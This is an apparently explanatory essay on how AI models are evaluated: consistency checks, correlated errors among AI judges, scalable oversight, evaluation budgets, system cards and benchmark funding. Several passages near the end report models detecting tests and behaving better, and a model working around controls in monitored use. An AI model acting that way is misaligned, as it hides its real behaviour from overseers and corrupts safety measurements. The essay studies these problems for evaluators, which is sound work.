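The conditional check did well on both sets, although picking the best of ten checks afterwards overstates its performance. The combined score was only slightly better than the MMLU error rate, which does not measure forecasting. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Another way of scoring the violations raised the combined correlations to 0.85 and 0.66.

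They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Evaluators can use these checks to compare long-range forecasters now, but the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that resolved within a few months.

### When the checks become a target

A forecaster can become perfectly consistent without becoming much more accurate. Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts by the smallest total amount that removed every contradiction. This improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. When they instead asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts, the contradictions also disappeared, but the Brier score got 4% worse.

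Their election example shows why. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5 points. The smallest correction that makes the two forecasts consistent changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first forecast was right and is now wrong, so an evaluator who cares only about the first question has lost accuracy.

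Yuan and colleagues improved accuracy more, by 9.3%, by training a small model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on several related questions and revise the forecasts. Contradictions fell by 82–90%. When they trained the model without a reward for consistency, contradictions fell by much less, but accuracy improved just as much. Hiding the reasoning reduced the accuracy gain to 2.7%, even though most of the contradictions still disappeared. The accuracy gain seems to have come from the extra evidence in the reasoning.

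Paleka and colleagues had already found something similar with GPT-4o mini. Correcting its forecasts to satisfy certain checks made it more consistent on those checks but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check and several others while knowing nothing. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%, which may be one reason that check was more informative.

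If developers train a model on a set of checks, a good score on them is weak evidence that its answers are accurate. Evaluators can keep some checks secret or have another model invent new ones. A contradiction on a new check would still prove an error, but a model trained to be consistent in general could pass the check and be wrong.

### Consistent and wrong

Even without such training, strong models often make the same mistake however an evaluator phrases the question. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, along with reworded, translated and otherwise altered versions. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

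Consistency still helped predict whether an answer was correct. About 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones, so keeping only consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Further rewording would not have exposed most of the remaining mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the share of consistent mistakes on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field. This still requires gold labels, so the share remains unknown where no human can supply them.

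Repeating a question has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. The correlation between a model's self-agreement and its correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and self-agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Comparing several models can reveal more than questioning one. If two models disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, then on each of those questions one of them is wrong, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning, which rules out some combinations of accuracies without assuming anything about how the models err.

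Estimating error rates without knowing the true answers requires an assumption. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method to estimate how often the people who fill in patient records make mistakes. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each observer's error rates against that guess, then improves the guess by giving more weight to the reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

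The usual version assumes that errors are independent. Once the true answer is fixed, one observer's mistake must not make another's more or less likely. Platanios et al. (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show that agreement rates then determine the error rates exactly. For yes-or-no questions, let *e*_A and *e*_B be the error rates of models A and B. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

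*a*_AB = (1 − *e*_A)(1 − *e*_B) + *e*_A*e*_B

Writing *q* for 1 − 2*e* turns this into 2*a*_AB − 1 = *q*_A*q*_B. With a third model, C, there are three such equations and three unknowns, and

*q*_A² = (2*a*_AB − 1)(2*a*_AC − 1)/(2*a*_BC − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then *q*_A² is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so *q*_A is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so the evaluator must also assume that the models are mostly better than chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses a similar product structure to handle many models efficiently.

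Now suppose that 10% of the questions contain a trap that all three models fall into, and the other 90% are as before. The agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, because the models always agree on the trap questions.

| Model | Estimate from agreement | True accuracy if all three fall into the trap | True accuracy if all three avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81% | 91% |
| B | 83% | 72% | 82% |
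| C | 74% | 63% | 73% |

The agreement rates are identical whether the models all fall into the trap or all avoid it, so no method that uses only agreement rates can distinguish the two cases. Platanios et al. also give methods that allow for dependent errors, and their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on two datasets. These methods replace the independence assumption with weaker ones, which an evaluator can't fully check without labels.

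### Strong models share their mistakes

The independence assumption is badly wrong for current models. By the same formula as for grouped test items, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. This never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however many judges vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

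Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method and weighting votes by accuracy. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, since people also disagree about many of these sentences.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that better models' errors were more strongly correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two replies 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For five smaller open-weight models, the correlation was 0.20. The 0.56 estimate comes from only 400 comparisons and has a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68.

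Older research supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as capability rose. Agreement may therefore become less trustworthy as models improve and experts become less able to check their answers.

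A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting, but this correlation is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. When an unlikely event happens, all good forecasters miss in the same direction, so some of this correlation would remain even if every model assigned the correct probabilities.

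Repeated answers from one model aren't independent votes either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated error from repeated judgements by seven models, using a standard method that assumes the judgements are independent. In all 42 settings, the estimate was lower than the total error rate measured against human labels.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores a model by how much its answers help predict other models' answers. In experiments on models of very different sizes, the method distinguished better models from worse ones without gold labels. Correlated errors remain a risk, because a mistake that all the models share would also help predict their answers.

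### Testing the overseer with hidden answers

Evaluators can also test the method of supervision itself, using items whose answers they know but the overseer doesn't. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising models whose work people can't easily judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes a test called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end.

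In a medical version, people with no clinical training would try to make a model give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or the medical literature. Doctors' answers would then show how well these non-experts had done.

Suppose overseers use some method to judge 200 answers, and 170 of their verdicts are right according to the hidden key. Their accuracy is 85%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 89%. The evaluator can reuse the key to compare other methods, as long as the overseers and their AI assistants haven't seen it. The result applies to these overseers, this model and items like these. It doesn't show that the method works when the model knows more than the experts.

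Harder items can make the same method much less reliable, as in this made-up example.

| Items | Answers the model gets right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 80% | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| Harder items, equally good overseer | 40% | 95% | 20% | 24% |
| Harder items, more persuasive mistakes | 40% | 95% | 50% | 44% |

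The test measures only the first row. On items too hard for any human, nobody can measure the model's accuracy or the share of wrong answers the overseer accepts.

### Beyond the hardest known answers

Evaluators can partly test whether results carry over to harder items. They can study a method on school and undergraduate questions, predict how well it will do on graduate questions, and then check the prediction against answers that were withheld. Several correct predictions in a row would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show whether the results carry over to questions that experts can't answer.

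The trend could change at that step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gave each player an Elo rating specific to the game. In their model, this rating rises linearly with general ability between two plateaus, one for players too weak to do the task and one for players who have mastered it. An evaluator who has measured only the linear part can't tell where the next plateau begins. They fitted the model to four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code, and worked out in theory when a chain of models, each overseeing a stronger one, would succeed.

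Other experiments use a weaker model in place of the human. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers trained strong models on imperfect labels from weaker ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) instead looks for ways to make models good at hard tasks for which human supervision may be unavailable. Researchers need known answers to tell whether such training worked, so these experiments also only simulate the superhuman case.

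Oversight may work differently on questions that experts can answer than on questions that no expert can. If experts can answer a question, the facts and methods needed to check an answer already exist, and an overseer can look them up or recognise them when an assistant explains them. If no expert can, a sound argument and a subtly flawed one may look equally unfamiliar to the overseer. A model that could tell test questions from real ones might also behave well only on the tests.

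In a few fields, evaluators can hide from overseers answers that no human could have worked out. Overseers could judge a model's proof of an open problem before Lean checks it, or say who wins a chess endgame before seeing the tablebase. Success would be evidence that the method works beyond human ability in that field. Applying the result to medical or legal advice would still require assuming that overseers can spot a model's mistakes there as well as in mathematics or chess.

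## How developers and evaluators divide the budget

Suppose an evaluator has $250,000 a year to measure how well new models do open-ended professional work, and an expert charges $100 to grade one task. If the evaluator splits the budget equally among five releases, it can buy 500 gold labels for each, enough to measure a score near 50% to within about 4.4 points. An AI judge that doubled the effective number of labels would narrow the margin to 3.1 points. A judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't improve on that, and even matching it requires many more than 500 prompts.

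Five releases a year is a modest assumption. Anthropic alone released at least six models between April and November 2026, announcing the latest in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An evaluator who covers several developers can't buy 500 labels for everything.

### Stretching the $250,000

The simplest saving is to skip some releases and spend more on the rest.

| Releases tested | Gold labels for each | 95% margin | Margin if a judge doubles the labels' worth |
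|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | ±4.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| 3 | 833 | ±3.4 points | ±2.4 points |
| 2 | 1,250 | ±2.8 points | ±2.0 points |
| 1 | 2,500 | ±2.0 points | ±1.4 points |

METR skips some model releases because it has limited staff time. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models METR had not measured.

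If someone still needs a verdict on a model that evaluators skipped, the usual substitute for testing is to compare it with a model they have already tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, does this for some risks, on the grounds that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risks Anthropic had already assessed. On Anthropic's own capability index in September, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 159.5. The uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, so the July judgement may have been right. But a model that is equal overall can still be stronger in the one area that matters, and only a test in that area would show the difference.

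Sharing tasks between models saves money because each task is written only once. If the $100 covers only the grading and each task costs another $400 to write, a budget of $50,000 per release buys 100 new tasks each time, for a margin of ±9.8 points. If one set is used for all five releases, the same total buys 277 tasks, which narrows the margin to ±5.9 points. But the tasks may leak or become too easy before the year ends.

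Shared tasks also make comparisons more precise. With 500 separate tasks per release, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 8.9 points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If both models take the same 500 tasks and receive different verdicts on a quarter of them, the required gap falls to 6.2 points. If each release improves by 2 points, the evaluator will usually miss the change from one release to the next but will probably detect the 8-point change from the first to the fifth.

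Asking a less precise question saves the most money. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model passes more than half the tasks, and can accept either decision if the true score is between 45% and 55%. The evaluator can use the sequential test that chess programmers use, and stop collecting labels as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With a 5% risk of error at each end of that range, this takes about 130 labels on average if the true score is 45% or 55%, and about 215 if it is exactly 50%. Testing a model that scores 70% takes only about 37 labels, which cost $3,700 instead of $50,000.

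The evaluator can combine these methods. It could spend $30,000 on automatic tests for all five releases and set aside $107,500 for five sequential tests, which would cover their average cost even if every model scores 50%. The remaining $112,500 would buy 1,125 labels for the release that seems to have improved most, enough to measure its score to within 2.9 points.

Labels have no value for a decision that no result would change. For example, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that its recent models can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It applies safeguards as if they can, so a more precise measurement would make little practical difference.

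### What supports the verdicts in a system card

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses nearly every source of ground truth, but in very different amounts.

| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | How its work gets marked | Evidence behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical weapons | Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | 3 experts |
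| Plan to protect a crop from an engineered disease | Independent experts grade the plans | 5 teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist |
| Designing RNA sequences | A partner company compares them with unpublished data | 8 attempts, with 57 people for comparison |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | Known results for unpublished sequences | 1,000 sequences |
| Diagnosing old faults in Anthropic's systems | An AI judge compares the answer with the cause engineers found | Faults that engineers had already solved |
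| Exploiting software flaws (ExploitBench) | Programs check each step | 41 flaws, several attempts each |

Labels for CoBench, the diagnosis test, took almost no extra work because engineers had to find the causes anyway. The RNA test reuses human results that the partner, Dyno Therapeutics, has collected since 2018. ExploitBench needs no expert marking, but repeated attempts at 41 flaws provide little evidence about performance on other flaws. For a score near 50%, the margin of error could be as wide as ±15 points.

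Evaluators have the least evidence about the most serious risks. Anthropic's most serious threshold for chemical and biological risk is whether a model could replace the few specialists able to develop a new weapon. Of three chemists, two rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. None gave it the top rating, reserved for world-leading insight. But even if 63% of such experts would have given the top rating, a random panel of three would include none of them 5% of the time. With a panel of nine, there would be the same 5% chance of missing them all if 28% of experts would have given that rating.

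The crop exercise had too few teams to show a statistically significant difference between specialists and generalists. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three did not, so even if expertise made no difference, the specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise, which is plausible but hard to establish with five teams.

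In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agree that the model probably does not cross the threshold, but object that the determination may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic has not disclosed any independent assessment of this risk. They want more experts and an outside assessor with access to the unpublished evidence.

Anthropic's exercises for Mythos 5.2 in November were larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These are informed guesses, since nobody observed the work being done without the model.

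A trial with a control group would replace the guesses with measured outcomes. Suppose 20% of people could produce a workable plan without the model and 50% could with it. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 36 people in each group. At 16 hours each and $100 an hour, the time of both groups would cost about $115,000, nearly half of the example budget, and graders would still have to read the plans. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two biology "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people. Anthropic may omit such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment.

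### When nobody can test the outcome

Nobody can safely find out whether a model's plan for a weapon would work, so evaluators have to measure something else. In one automatic test, a model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to retire the test because its scoring may reject valid approaches and accept designs that wouldn't function. More runs would not fix this, because correcting the scoring would require knowing which designs function, and nobody should produce that information.

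As models pass the automatic tests, evaluations depend more on judgement. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's older tests of AI research skill, so Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called one of its conclusions "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

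In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, Mowshowitz writes that the tests for the highest thresholds have drifted into "largely vibe checks". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but wants Anthropic to state what result would have triggered the biology threshold. This seems a fair request because, although experts' judgement can be good evidence, fixing a threshold in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

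Even a numerical threshold doesn't help if the measurement is too imprecise. In September, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI research as a sign of dangerous automation. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated by November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the threshold had not been crossed. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether the true factor is above or below 2. No direct label exists either, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

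### METR's human baselines

METR can calculate its main measure, the time horizon, without experts grading most of the models' work, but it needs people to do the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, used 170 tasks and more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, those attempts would cost about $253,000, roughly the whole annual budget in the example.

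METR can reuse these times for every model. When it expanded the set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The original human work comes to about $18,000 for each of those models.

Longer tasks cost much more. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts, and people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets with longer tasks. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts failed after the same amount of time. Each task would then take 240 hours of work and cost $24,000, so thirty tasks would cost $720,000. METR already warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

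The human times are also imperfect labels. METR's contractors know less about each project than the project's experienced staff would, so their times probably overstate how long those staff would need. The contractors also had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so METR puts little weight on how often they succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that those success rates are still useful, because comparing models with imperfect human results is better than holding models to the same success rate at every task length.

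Testing a new model then takes about 1,000 runs, six per task. In theory the runs take a day, but the whole process usually takes one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review runs in which the model may have cheated. Automatic scoring therefore still uses some human labels, mostly for these suspicious runs.

Outside evaluators have less time when they test a model before its release. METR had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. From this evidence, METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

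Government institutes provide some of the software and guidance that evaluators share. The UK AI Security Institute develops Inspect, free software for running evaluations. METR has moved its tests to Inspect, and Adamczewski and Bloom used it to build the agent for FrontierMath Erdős. The institute also ran its own tests of Mythos 5.2. In the United States, NIST has published the statistical guidance on what conclusions a benchmark score can support. Shared software and guidance save each evaluator some engineering work, but evaluators still need someone to supply the labels.

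### Who pays and who sees the answers

Expensive labels often need a rich sponsor, and the richest sponsors tend to be the developers of the models under test. FrontierMath is the best-known case. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and can see all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-question holdout set.

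OpenAI could gain an unfair advantage by training on the solutions or using them to choose between versions of a model. Rivals can't do the same, since Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the material. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor, and received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote questions did not know about the arrangement.

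Epoch AI replied that it had approached several funders and needed substantial resources, and that it remains free to test any model and publish the results. It accepted that it should have been more open with contributors and promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and access from the start.

The holdout is a useful safeguard, but it can reliably detect only a large unfair advantage. Suppose a model scores about 50% on the 50 holdout questions and has an unfair advantage on the other 250. If the two sets are equally hard, the advantage would have to be about 22 percentage points for a comparison of the scores to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI also has the holdout questions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them. Outsiders therefore have to rely partly on trust that OpenAI hasn't misused its access, though none of this is evidence that it has.

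Epoch AI made different arrangements for its benchmark of unsolved problems. It owns the problems, received support from Schmidt Sciences, and sells access to the programs that check solutions. Anyone can buy access, though so far only OpenAI has, and the proceeds pay for more problems. Buyers get no answer key, but they can use the programs to train models or to check many attempts before announcing one. To compare a buyer's model with a rival's, a reader therefore needs to know how many attempts each developer made and whether it had the programs.

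First Proof accepts money from developers without giving them ownership. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, it has received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and money from Google.org was pending in June 2026. The donations help pay for problems and referees but not editors or directors. Mathematicians who contribute problems agree not to work or consult for AI companies for several months around the test. Refereeing is blind, and First Proof publishes the reports.

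Those rules give a donor little opportunity to influence a verdict. They do less to protect the organisers' own choices, such as which systems may enter, and an organisation that needs another donation next year may be reluctant to offend a donor. First Proof also raises money from foundations, partly to test systems from universities, which makes it less dependent on any one company.

### Where another $10,000 would help most

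One way to find the binding constraint is to ask what a little more money would buy. The table assumes that referees for First Proof earn $100 an hour and that a model's answer to an ordinary professional task costs $1.

| Evaluation | Computing per task | Marking per task | What another $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work in the $250,000 plan | $1 | $100 | About 100 graded answers |
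| First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $12 | $1,230 | 8 refereed solutions |
| First Proof, ProofCouncil | $320 | $1,230 | 6 refereed solutions |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Up to $300 | Almost nothing | At least 33 attempts |

For professional work, grading accounts for 99% of the cost. Halving the experts' price would nearly double the number of answers the evaluator could grade, while free computing would barely change it. Labels are clearly the binding constraint here. They are also the binding constraint for First Proof, though less tightly when a system spends hundreds of dollars on each problem.

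By contrast, FrontierMath Erdős limits spending on its 68 attempts to $20,400 per model. At that limit, five releases would cost $102,000, or 41% of the example budget, without any expert grading. Actual costs can be higher. GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful attempts exceeded their limit and cost $545 to $572 each, so its whole run probably cost about $37,000.

The result was imprecise even though the labels were free. If Astra's two successes came from a random sample of similar problems, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 1% to 10%. Narrowing that interval would require more problems and more computing.

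Computing can also limit tests that seem to depend on experts. In the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 could use a million tokens per attempt, which cost about $50, while people could work for two to three hours. The outside reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and suspect that a larger allowance would raise the model's score. All eight attempts cost about $400, and even ten times that would be cheap compared with expert grading, so the token limit was more a choice than a necessity.

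The choice of tasks is a more serious rival to labels as the binding constraint. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that many of METR's tasks are very unlike real work, partly because a program has to be able to score them. METR acknowledges the problem and has found that models do substantially worse when graders assess the work as a whole. But evaluators use unrealistic tasks partly because realistic ones need expensive human verdicts, so some of the apparent shortage of good tasks is really a shortage of labels.

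METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a trial that measured how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks without it. Newer models made the trial unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Many developers also use AI agents to work on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long each task takes. Paying experts to grade more of the work would not solve either problem.

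No number of labels can remove the error that arises when a model behaves differently because it detects a test. METR reports that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and that they can and do behave better as a result. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves in 0.2% of those, but misbehaves in 2% of unrecognised tests and real uses. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%. Even with unlimited perfect labels, the evaluator would underestimate the real rate by a factor of about five.

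Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may be more aware of tests than Anthropic believes. METR is considering more realistic simulations, tools that detect when a model is thinking about being tested, and investigations of real incidents. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure counts only the cases the monitoring caught, so an evaluator still needs to label a random sample of the uses that raised no alarm.

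A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for tests of how it chooses to behave. It matters less for tests of ability, because a model can't fake a proof that Lean accepts, although it could deliberately fail to find one. The tightest limit therefore depends on the kind of test. It is labels for expert work, computing power and the supply of problems for formal mathematics, the supply of suitable tasks for long software projects, and awareness for good behaviour. But as models become too capable for the automatic tests, developers have tended to rely on expert judgement instead, which makes labels scarcer for the tests that decisions about dangerous abilities depend on.

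### Choosing a source of ground truth

An evaluator should start with the decision the result will inform and write down which results would change it. This determines how precise the evaluation must be and may show that no new labels are needed. The evaluator can then go down the table and stop at the first row that fits the task.

| Kind of task | Source of ground truth | Where most of the money should go |
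|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | Verifier, proof checker or software tests | Computing, new problems, and people to check that the program tests the right thing |
| The answer is already known but unpublished | Answer key, laboratory results or solved cases from ordinary work | Checking the key and keeping it secret |
| Rules decide a winner | Results of games or other contests | Many matches, and opponents trained to find weaknesses |
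| The outcome will arrive before the model is obsolete | Resolving questions or experiments | Many unrelated questions or samples |
| Experts can judge the answer | Gold labels on a random sample, plus an AI judge if it tracks them well | Experts' time, spread over many tasks |
| Experts can judge only parts of the answer | Checks of disputed steps, and consistency checks | Finding errors, without claiming to measure accuracy |
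| Testing the outcome would be dangerous | Safer substitutes and trials with a control group | More experts, independent review, and safeguards that don't depend on a precise result |

In the example, a pilot of about 50 expert-graded tasks with two graders each would cost $10,000. It would show how often experts agree and whether an AI judge is worth using. The pilot's labels can count towards the final score if the evaluator chose the tasks at random and didn't use them to tune the judge.

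Many tasks fit more than one row. When a model designs a drug molecule, a quick laboratory test can measure binding, and experts can then judge whether the molecule is worth developing. The evaluator should report the two results separately.

Readers also need enough detail to tell how much evidence supports a score. The evaluator should publish the number of different tasks, runs, and gold labels. For expert panels, it should also report how many people took part, how it chose and paid them, and how much they disagreed. For AI judges, it should report how closely their verdicts matched the experts' on the model under test.

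The report should state how much computing each attempt could use and which releases the evaluator skipped. It should also name who paid for the questions, who owns them, and every developer that has seen the questions, the answers or the checking program. If a threshold matters, the report should say when the evaluator set it. If the model showed signs of recognising the test, the report should say how often. When evidence has to stay private, the evaluator should at least tell readers that it exists and what it was for, as METR did with a source on Mythos 5.1 that it could not disclose.
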